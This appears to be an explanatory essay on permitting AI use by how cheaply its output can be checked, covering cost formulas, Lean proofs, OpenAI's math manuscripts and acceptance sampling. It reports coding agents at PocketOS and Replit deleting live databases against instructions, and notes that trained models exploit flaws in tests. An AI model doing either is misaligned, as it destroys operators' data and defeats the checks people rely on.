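# Permitting AI use according to how cheaply its output can be checked

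## The proposal and the arithmetic behind it

Organisations that let staff use artificial intelligence (AI) usually forbid it for some tasks. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that write text or computer code on request. Their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones, so whoever writes the rules has to decide where staff may rely on the output.

Most rules restrict AI use according to the importance of the task: the more a decision can affect somebody's home, health or money, the tighter the restriction. A housing association, for example, might let its staff use a chatbot to write a summer-party invitation but not an eviction notice. A class of uses defined this way is an importance tier. US federal agencies use such tiers.

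The rival principle permits AI use according to how easily people can check the output. A check-cost tier is a class of uses that are about equally easy to check. The same housing association might let a chatbot look for arithmetic errors in its annual accounts, since a bookkeeper can confirm or dismiss each reported error in a minute. It might forbid the chatbot to summarise the recording of a five-hour residents' meeting, since the only sure way to check the summary is to listen to the whole recording. The two principles lead to different decisions on both tasks, because the accounts matter a good deal and the meeting summary may hardly matter at all.

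### Early versions of the checking principle

The idea is nearly as old as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The next month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published advice on the site now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a chatbot with no grasp of truth could still be very useful for three kinds of task: those where the user can easily check the answer, those where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction, and those where the training data contain a source of truth, such as translation. Only the first kind depends on checking. Fiction qualifies because errors do no harm, and translation because they are rare.

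Their example of an easy check was debugging, the search for faults in a program. A programmer can generally confirm a fault easily once the chatbot has pointed to it. They were much less sure about asking a chatbot to write new code, because checking that the code has no faults might take longer than writing it by hand. How much work a check takes therefore depends on what someone needs to confirm. In a minute, the bookkeeper can confirm a slip that the chatbot has found, but not that the chatbot found them all.

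Narayanan and Kapoor also described what may be the first ban based on how hard AI output is to check. Users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had posted thousands of wrong answers generated with ChatGPT. The answers were in the right style, so only experts could weed them out. The company banned ChatGPT answers within a week, even though answering a programming question on a website is not an important task by most standards.

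A month later Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer specialising in AI and data policy, turned similar advice into a flowchart. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, reproduced it in a guide for universities, and Royal Roads University copied it from there. *AI basics*, a page for students at Australian Catholic University, gives the steps in words. If it doesn't matter whether the output is true, ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does matter, the user must have the expertise to verify the output, and must be able and willing to take full responsibility, legal and moral, for any inaccuracy they miss. Anyone who meets both conditions may use ChatGPT but should verify every word and sentence, and anyone else should not use it. Tel Aviv University gave the chart to doctoral students, and Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?* is a French adaptation.

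This early form of the checking principle already mixes checking with importance. Whether truth matters depends on the stakes, and responsibility for missed errors concerns who bears the consequences when the check fails. Only the middle step, whether the user has the expertise to verify the output, concerns checking, and it does not account for time. An expert may need a minute or a week to verify a document. Purgathofer criticised the chart in February 2023 for a different reason, which was that not every output is true or false. A song in the style of Nick Cave is neither, but it can be bad. A workable rule therefore needs to count any defect that matters for the use as an error.

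Vereckey's *4 questions to ask before swapping out human labor for AI* reports that in a 2023 talk, John Horton of MIT called the cost that Tiulkanov left out "evaluation cost". Horton contrasted a meeting agenda, which anyone can judge at a glance, with a will, whose faults may come to light only after the person who signed it has died. For wills, he advised staying with a human lawyer for the time being.

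*How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* (2026), by mySociety, a British charity that builds civic websites, comes closest to a full scheme. It sorts tasks by how hard a solution is to produce without AI and how hard it is to verify. AI brings the largest benefit when production is hard and verification is easy. When the reverse is true, mySociety advises getting a human to do the task. When both are hard, it advises breaking the verification problem into smaller ones. For example, mySociety wanted to list the members of UK parliamentary groups from dozens of websites, but worried that a language model would invent members. It therefore wrote code to test whether each extracted name appeared on the relevant site. This made the output easy to verify, so the task became one where AI use is permitted, even though it was no less important than before.

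The matrix has no axis for importance, but importance still affects which tasks it leaves to people. To illustrate those tasks, mySociety cites LawTrace, a Taiwanese website on legislation whose makers avoided AI because their users needed accuracy above all. The matrix is advice about where AI is worth the trouble, not a rule about who may use it. For its own staff, mySociety keeps a register of AI uses and discusses the entries at regular meetings, according to *AI self-governance* (2026).

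No institution appears to set its permissions for AI use solely by how easily its output can be checked. There are also possible criteria besides importance and ease of checking. *Most AI Policies Ask the Wrong Question* (2026), published on the University of Wisconsin law-library blog WisBlawg, presents a scheme that sorts lawyers' uses of AI by the mental work the AI takes over, in seven modes from mechanical retrieval to professional judgement. The scheme includes checking as a condition of use, allowing lawyers to use AI for retrieval if they verify the results and the output links back to its sources.

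People may have been following the checking principle without any rule. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. They doubt that this will last. They expect trouble with work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because competition gives firms a reason to deploy the AI and skip the verification. If so, a rule based on the cost of checking would have to constrain firms in the cases where they most want to ignore it.

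### What an output costs, checked and unchecked

Whether a check is worth its price depends on five quantities:

- p, the error rate: the share of AI outputs that contain an error that matters for the use
- c, the check cost: the time and money needed to check one output before anyone uses it
- d, the detection rate: the share of wrong outputs that the check catches
- L, the failure cost: the harm done when somebody uses a wrong output
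- r, the repair cost: the cost of correcting an output once the check has found it wrong

If nobody checks, a share p of the outputs goes on to do harm L, and the average cost of an output is

pL.

If somebody checks, every output costs c. A share p(1 − d) is wrong and slips through, at a cost of L each time. A share pd is wrong and caught, at a cost of r. The average is

c + p(1 − d)L + pdr.

The institution takes the lower of the two figures, adds the cost of generating the output, and permits AI if the total is less than the cost of having a human do the work, including the cost of human errors. The importance of the task enters the formula as L.

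Generating the output is usually a small part of the total time an AI-assisted task takes. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, calculates that total by adding the model's running time, an expert's reviewing time and, where the output fails, the time a human needs to fix it. OpenAI had announced that its best models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that including review and repair reduces the figure for the 2025 model GPT-5 to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Reviewing alone would limit the gain to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect.

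Suppose that generation is free and the AI errs in 5% of cases. Each check costs £2 and catches 90% of the errors, and each repair costs £10. A human would charge £50 per output and err 0.1% of the time. Out of 1,000 AI outputs, 50 are wrong, of which the checker catches 45 and misses five. The checks cost £2,000 and the repairs £450, and the total also depends on the cost of the five missed errors.

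| Route | Average cost if L = £100 | Average cost if L = £1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, unchecked | £5.00 | £50,000 |
| AI, check catches 90% | £2.95 | about £5,002 |
| AI, check catches 99% | about £2.55 | about £502 |
| Human, unchecked | £50.10 | £1,050 |

When an error costs £100, checked AI costs £2.95 per output and the human costs £50.10. When an error costs £1,000,000, the same AI with the same check costs about £5,002 and the human £1,050. The human becomes cheaper once an error costs more than roughly £11,900. The price of the check has almost no effect on this comparison, since doubling it would add only £2 to the £5,002. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would save £4,500 and make the AI cheaper than the human again, even if the institution paid another £547 per output for the better check.

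At very high stakes, only two numbers matter: the share of outputs that are wrong but pass the check, p(1 − d), and the human's error rate. If the AI errs 5% of the time and the human 0.1%, the check has to catch at least 98% of the AI's errors to match the human. A check can take very little time and effort and still catch far fewer than that.

The comparison favours the AI in one respect, because nobody checks the human's work. If the £2 check also catches 90% of human errors, a checked human costs about £152 when £1 million is at stake, well below the AI with the 99% check. An institution with a good check for an important task should probably apply it to everyone's work.

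Under the formula, a check saves more than it costs when c is less than pd(L − r), which in the example means when an error costs more than about £54. Below that figure, the institution does better to use the outputs unchecked and accept the errors. W. Edwards Deming's rule for factory inspection uses the same kind of comparison.

Others have published similar calculations that omit different terms. The "generative AI cost equation" in MIT Sloan's *Big-picture AI thinking* covers the cost of using the tool, adapting it, finding and fixing errors, and absorbing wrong answers. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, offers programmers a simpler test, which divides the time spent prompting, waiting and checking by the product of the time a human would need and the chance that the AI gets it right. A result above 1 means that the AI wastes time. If a task would take a human 45 minutes, and each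 AI attempt takes five minutes to prompt, one to wait and five to check, the AI saves time if it succeeds on one attempt in four but wastes time if it succeeds on one in five. Glyph acknowledges that errors can slip past the checker and do damage, but leaves them out because they are hard to model, which in effect sets d at 100%. This matters little for a small task, but for a large one the omitted term determines whether the AI is worth using.

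### Detection has a price

The example treats c and d as fixed, but in practice a reviewer who spends more time is more likely to catch an error. Lijo treats the check as a search. If the output contains an error, the chance that the reviewer has not found it after t minutes is e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. A sensible reviewer stops when one more minute of looking would save only one minute on average. At that point the share of outputs that are wrong and still get through equals κ/(L − r), with all three quantities in minutes.

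The AI's error rate does not appear in that expression. With five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to clean up after one that escapes, the share is about 0.85%. An AI that errs less often than that is not worth checking. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows how often the AI errs lets through 0.85% whether the AI is wrong 2% of the time or 20%, so a better AI shortens the work but leaves as many errors in the finished product. Making errors faster to find lowers κ, and fewer escape. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for taking the effort of checking seriously, and it implies measuring how much detection a minute of checking provides, rather than how long a single check takes. The exact result depends on the exponential curve. Lijo found that with other curves the escape rate changes as the AI improves.

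The reviewer also has to know the AI's error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI errs less than 0.85% of the time would require auditing 352 of its outputs and finding no errors. Guessing the rate instead is risky. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings, each containing nine figures. When the reviewer believed that the drafter erred one-tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. When it had the true rate, it missed none. The reviewer was a language model working to stated costs, so the experiment only suggests how people might behave.

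Another difficulty is that the institution rarely does the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against their own share of the loss when something goes wrong. If that share is smaller than the institution's, the worker may rationally check too little. A very small difference in checking skill can also switch a worker from doing the task by hand to handing it to the AI, even when their checking is still too weak for the institution to benefit.

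To show how such a model connects to data, Huang and colleagues took one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings. On 38 cases, the clinician alone matched the experts 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help 39.5%. From these figures and the reading times, they inferred that checking the AI's output took the clinician about 62% as long as an unaided reading but caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The detection estimate is fragile because the clinician with the AI's help matched the experts on 15 cases and the AI alone on 14, a difference of one X-ray.

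### Who can check, and whether the output will wait

All of this arithmetic assumes that someone can check the output and that the institution can hold it back until the check is over.

Without a competent checker, d is close to zero and more checking does not help. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, recommends against using AI to research new information that the judge "cannot verify independently". Judges may still use AI to remind them of material they would recognise as correct. The same guidance warns that people who go to court without a lawyer rarely have the skills to verify a chatbot's legal information. Because a judge can easily check some answers that such a litigant cannot check at all, a check-cost tier has to take account of the person as well as the task.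 A teaching handout from Caltech does this for students by recommending that AI be allowed where they can evaluate the output and restricted where they must first build the expertise to catch plausible errors.

People disagree about how much expertise a checker needs. Glyph holds that the human in charge must be able to do the whole job independently. Horton's experience suggests otherwise, since he got ChatGPT to write a working program in Perl, a programming language in which he was a complete novice. Both can be right about different tasks. A novice can see whether a program currently does what it should, but will probably not notice that it is insecure. If Glyph is right about most important work, the supply of checkers is also a concern, because experts learn their trade on the routine tasks that AI now takes over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and expect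 it to reduce the number of people who can verify anything difficult.

The hold-back condition is easy to meet for a letter or a report, which can wait until somebody has read it. It is harder to meet for an AI agent, which carries out actions such as running commands on a computer. If an action can be reversed, a later check can still limit the damage. Otherwise the harm has already happened by the time anyone looks, and the average loss is pL, the same as for unchecked output, no matter how easy or accurate the check is.

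In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, misread a routine task and deleted the company's live database and its backups. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. An engineer who saw the command beforehand could have rejected it in moments, so a rule based only on how easily output can be checked would have allowed the task. But the agent ran the command without waiting for anyone to review it.

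PocketOS did have a safeguard. Its agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Nine months earlier, an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, according to Fortune (2025). An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and the agent's reliability is what is in doubt. Backups can reduce the loss, but they don't restrict the agent. PocketOS's hosting company told Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it eventually recovered the data, which made L smaller than it first looked but left the agent just as free to act. To meet the hold-back condition, the barrier has to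 be outside the agent, such as an account without permission to delete or a system that won't run the command until an engineer approves it.

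## Machine-checked mathematics: a cheap and nearly perfect check

Unlike many commands to a live database, a mathematical proof can wait until someone has checked it. For a growing number of proofs, a computer does most of the checking and misses almost no errors. A rule that permits AI use according to how easily people can check its output should therefore work here if it works anywhere.

### How Lean checks a proof

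Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and unreliable. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had problems, and by the time Helfgott believed he had fixed them, the proof was more than 500 pages long. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it was not formally verified until November 2026.

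A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can test each one. Lean is the most popular language for writing such proofs, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*. The user supplies a statement and a proof of it. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. If one step fails, Lean rejects the whole proof.

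To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, we can write them as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. Their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m), and twice a whole number is even. The step from 2k + 2m to 2(k + m) uses a rule of arithmetic that Lean's library already contains. If the author had mistakenly written 2(k − m), no rule would justify the step, and the kernel would reject the proof.

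Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it, and however persuasive the surrounding prose is. The computation needed does not depend on how important the theorem is. The kernel also lets through almost no errors of reasoning, so it is suitable even when the stakes are very high. An institution that discards every proof Lean rejects could therefore use an AI that is wrong most of the time.

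An author can get round the kernel by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step, which makes Lean continue as if the step were there, or by adding the desired conclusion as a new axiom. Anyone can search the code for both. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files of one ten-result release contained neither, and that the proofs had also been prepared for re-checking by an independent kernel. A second kernel is useful because the first can have faults. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which can let a false proof through.

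### Solving a sudoku and checking one

Lean is useful because finding a proof can be far harder than checking it. Sudoku has the same property. The solver may try many candidates before filling the nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9. The checker only has to look at those 27 groups and confirm that the digits printed at the start are unchanged, which takes the same amount of work however hard the puzzle was to solve.

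*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), a post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, collects examples of tasks with and without this gap. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Preparation can also make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem immediately, and a programmer with a good set of test cases need not read every line of a solution. Preparing the key or the tests takes work, so it makes most sense when many outputs will need the same check.

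Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. A fast and accurate check allows more attempts and gives a clearer signal from each. Wei lists five properties that help:

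- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- speed: a check takes a few seconds
- scale: many solutions can go through the check at once
- low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

Fast, scalable checking keeps the check cost c low, and low noise keeps the detection rate d high. Without objective truth, people cannot agree on what counts as an error. Continuous reward helps the trainer but matters much less to an institution that only has to accept or reject an output.

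If Wei is right, AI should improve fastest on tasks whose output is easy to check. A rule that permits those tasks would then allow more useful work each year without anyone rewriting it. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks. But he also observes that a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular, so there is little evidence of how AI does on hard-to-check work. However, training also reinforces any answer that passes the check, including answers that exploit a flaw in it, as AI models have done with software tests.

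### Programs that stop

Computer scientists use the name NP for a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most of them believe that some of these problems are slow to solve. This does not imply that checking is easier than doing in general, because NP includes only problems with quick checks, and the belief leaves open how common such problems are.

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. It is trivial to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. Deciding whether an unknown program halts can be much harder. The checker can run it, and if it stops, the question is settled. If it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program.

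Helfgott's theorem shows how hard it can be to check what a short program will do. A few lines of code can go through the odd numbers from 7 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of three primes. There is no such number, so the program never stops, but a checker would have needed the 500-page proof to be sure of that.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the writer can choose an easy program while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. In everyday work, the checker can usually ask for something easier to check. A customer who just wants some program that halts can send back the one about odd numbers and ask for one without loops, which anyone who reads code can check at a glance. An editor can do the same with a muddled paragraph. The halting example therefore doesn't show that recognising one good output is harder than producing it, and people routinely review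 papers in much less time than it takes to write them.

Sending work back helps less when the whole output must be free of faults. An engineer can confirm a reported security hole by carrying out the attack, but cannot easily confirm that there are no others, and the bookkeeper has the same problem with the accounts. Reviewing a paper might look much harder if the reviewer had to catch every mistake.

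It also fails if a bad output looks simple and clear, which is especially a risk when whoever produced it has a reason to hide the fault. People disagree about how often this happens. In contests for writing deceptive code, laypeople can often follow the trick quickly once somebody points it out. This suggests that a second reviewer, or a second AI, could help a great deal. But the evidence doesn't include tricks that nobody has noticed, and a checker can't rely on someone to point them out.

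The checking principle still holds, because it requires only that some tasks be easy to check. But an institution has to establish how hard the output is to check for each task, and it can make checking easier by restricting the output's form. Many websites make users write in a simple formatting language because it is hard to verify that ordinary web code is harmless. Lean similarly requires proofs to be written in a formal language. Checking whether such a proof establishes a claim is routine, even though deciding whether an arbitrary mathematical claim is true can be impossibly hard, so whoever submits an argument has to make it checkable.

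### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, the scarce resource is people who can tell whether the papers are right.

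About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The others had only the written argument. OpenAI warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing 722. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel catches this kind of error.

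This is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks, because the three withdrawals came from a single error and about 55% of the papers had no code. Even if Lean were useless, one random error would more likely than not have been in a paper without code. The reason to trust the kernel is how it works, not this count. Leech and colleagues note that 14 other papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

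Lean greatly reduces how much a person has to read to check a proof. One of the manuscripts shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Lean lets someone check this result by running the code and reading a nine-line formal statement, whereas a specialist would otherwise have to work through 199 pages. Even a careful reading of those pages could miss errors. Quanta Magazine reports that when the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

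Running the code is usually the smaller job, but it is not always easy. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines. The Xena post describes its author's attempt to run the proof on his own machine, inside a sandbox in case the AI-written code deleted his files. The machine ran out of memory. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

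Somebody also has to write the formal proof, and until recently that took so much expert labour that most mathematicians never tried. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formalise their own papers. Checking a proof now takes much less human labour because AI translates it into Lean, and nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning because the kernel checks it. A person still has to read the Lean statement of the theorem, or else trust that the AI translated it correctly.

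### What Lean leaves to people

Specification fidelity is how well the condition a check tests matches what the user needs. The kernel verifies that a proof proves the statement written in Lean, but it cannot verify that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. According to noze, a mistake in the statement triggers no warning and produces "a theorem that is true and off target".

The Xena post uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

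Lean would, however, accept a disproof. An AI that had to settle the statement either way could submit the case where all three numbers are zero, and Lean would correctly confirm that the statement labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false. It would be false only because somebody had left out the word "positive", and a person who saw the label and the verdict, but not the two lines of code between them, would not know about the omission.

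OpenAI's release contains a subtler mismatch. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Lean has confirmed an impressive result, but not the one people would cite the paper for. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, an institution that accepted every paper with working Lean code would be relying on an unchecked main theorem in roughly one case in eight.

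Checking the formal statements against the papers is a separate job, and it lagged well behind the release. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not done the necessary tests for many of the papers, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

The amount of work this job takes varies enormously. The nine-line statement about the zeta function is easy to check because it uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI wrote. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they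 were satisfied with Axiom's work, but the Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. The argument has some force, because a slip in a definition will often make a theorem false, as the zero did to Fermat's, and the kernel will then reject any proof of it. But some slips only weaken a theorem, which leaves it true and usually makes it easier to prove. Only a reader who knows the intended theorem will catch those.

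Once a definition is trusted, nobody has to repeat that reading for each later theorem that uses it. But a bad definition would affect all of those theorems too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new tools but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage.

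Even when a formal statement is correct and readable, the check covers only that statement. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers that claim to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. One exception would be enough to refute it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public report on a run of the code states that Lean accepted a proof of one. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, and mathematicians still have to read the papers to check that claim.

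## Factory inspection applied to batches of AI output

Most AI output has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so a person has to read it. If an AI has written 10,000 summaries of customer complaints, reading every one could cost more than the AI saves. The institution can instead read a random sample and decide from it whether to use the whole batch. Factories call this acceptance sampling. It can make an expensive check cheap. If reading a summary costs £2, reading 50 costs £100, or a penny for each summary in the batch. But if the batch is accepted, the other 9,950 summaries are used unread, along with any errors they contain.

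### Judging a batch by a sample

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, developed the method between the world wars, and the US military then used it to test bullets. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, explains that test-firing every bullet would leave none to ship, while testing none might mean discovering the bad ones in battle. The military's tables grew into a standard called MIL-STD-105, which became the basis for the American standard Z1.4 and the international standard ISO 2859-1.

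A lot is a batch of similar items from the same process. The inspector draws a fixed number of items at random from each lot, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if the count does not exceed a set number. That number depends on the acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate the buyer will tolerate from the process. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good lot, which wastes the producer's work, the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad lot, which harms the buyer, the consumer's risk. CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, gives 5% and 10% as the usual targets for the two.

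Suppose the inspector checks 50 items and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. If a share p of the lot is defective, the chance of finding no defective items is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and the chance of finding exactly one is 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹. The chance of acceptance is the sum of the two.

| Defect rate in the lot | Chance that the inspector accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 8% | 8% |

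With this plan, a buyer who tolerates a 1% defect rate would still accept more than a quarter of lots with a 5% rate. For a lot of 5,000 items and a limit of 1%, Z1.4 prescribes a sample of 200 and allows five defects. The Z1.4 plan accepts about 98% of lots with a 1% defect rate but only 6% of those with a 5% rate.

A sample's power to tell good batches from bad depends mainly on how many items are checked, not on what fraction of the batch they make up, so the sample can grow much more slowly than the batch. Reviewing a flat 10% of AI output therefore checks too few items in a small batch and more than necessary in a large one. Deciding whether a batch is good enough can also take fewer checks than estimating its error rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues found in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that acceptance sampling reduced the number of labels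 experts had to check by up to 50%, with the same statistical guarantees.

The standards also adjust the sample to the producer's record. Under one version of MIL-STD-105, an inspector could switch to smaller samples after accepting ten lots in a row if those lots had few defects in total, production was continuous and the responsible authority agreed. If a later sample had too many defects, normal inspection resumed with the next lot. Producers with a poor record face larger samples or stricter limits.

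TianPan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a post on a software blog, proposes the same system for AI agents. If three of 50 sampled outputs are defective, the post recommends that a person review all the others in the batch, since fixing only those three would not improve the rest. It also sets different limits for different kinds of output, such as 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong decisions about refunds. Factory inspection exists because checking everything is expensive, but it has taken importance into account from the start. In 1942 Dodge described a system in which inspection became heavier "in direct relation to the importance of the characteristics inspected".

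The batch also has to wait until someone has checked the sample. A company can hold back 10,000 summaries for an afternoon, but a chatbot's answers reach customers immediately. Sampling those answers can only help the company decide whether to leave the chatbot running.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that under certain conditions a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Here c is the cost of inspecting one part, p the share of bad parts, and L the cost of dealing with a bad part once it is inside a finished product. Inspecting every part costs c per part, and inspecting none costs pL on average. The factory has to replace the bad parts either way, so the cost of replacements cancels out. Full inspection is cheaper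 when c is less than pL, or in other words when

p > c/L.

Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than both inspecting all of them and inspecting none. If the factory inspects a fraction f of the parts, the average cost per part is fc + (1 − f)pL. This changes in a straight line from pL when f = 0 to c when f = 1, so the lowest cost is at one end.

One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking would pay if more than 0.05% of transactions contained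 mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

A check is worth doing when the error rate is higher than the ratio of the check's cost to the cost of a failure. Neither the cost of the check nor the importance of the mistake is enough to decide this alone. The two checks cost almost the same, but only one was worth doing. If the store's check had cost $1, the break-even rate would have been 0.2% and the store would have done better to stop checking, even though a mistake would still have cost $500.

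The rule assumes that the factory considers one kind of part at a time, can get replacements, and tests the finished product before shipping it. It also assumes that the product fails this test if, and only if, the part is bad. The calculation further assumes that inspection catches every bad part, which makes it a special case of the earlier formula for checked and unchecked output.

The assumption about the final test often doesn't hold for AI output. A television with a bad circuit fails on the test bench, but a report with a wrong figure looks just like one with the right figure. The error may therefore reach someone who relies on it, in which case L is the harm to that person rather than a repair bill. The institution also doesn't learn its error rate from counting failures at the final test.

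Finally, the factory has to know p, and p has to be stable. Even a factory that has stopped routine inspection must still test enough parts to notice if the supplier's process changes. If quality is erratic, sampling is worth its cost because it shows which batches are above the break-even rate. An institution with a new AI tool is in a similar position because it doesn't yet know how often the tool is wrong.

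### How many clean checks are enough

Suppose a checker draws n outputs at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some value, we look for the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

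p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, fifty clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At £2 per check, these would cost about £6,000 and £60,000. Lijo's figure of 352 clean audits comes from the same arithmetic.

These figures assume the checker finds no errors. A single error in the sample raises the number of checks needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Even an AI that errs once in 2,000 outputs, half the allowed rate, would get through 3,000 checks without an error only 22% of the time. If the checker catches only 90% of errors, the 3,000 checks become about 3,300.

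Together, the rule of three and Deming's rule imply that showing it is safe to stop checking costs as much as three mistakes, whatever the cost of a single check. Under Deming's rule, leaving outputs unchecked makes sense if the error rate is below c/L. A clean sample of n outputs shows this if 3/n is no more than c/L, so the checker needs 3L/c checks, which at c each cost 3L in total. Deming's department store, for example, would need 6,000 clean checks, costing $1,500, to show that it could safely stop checking.

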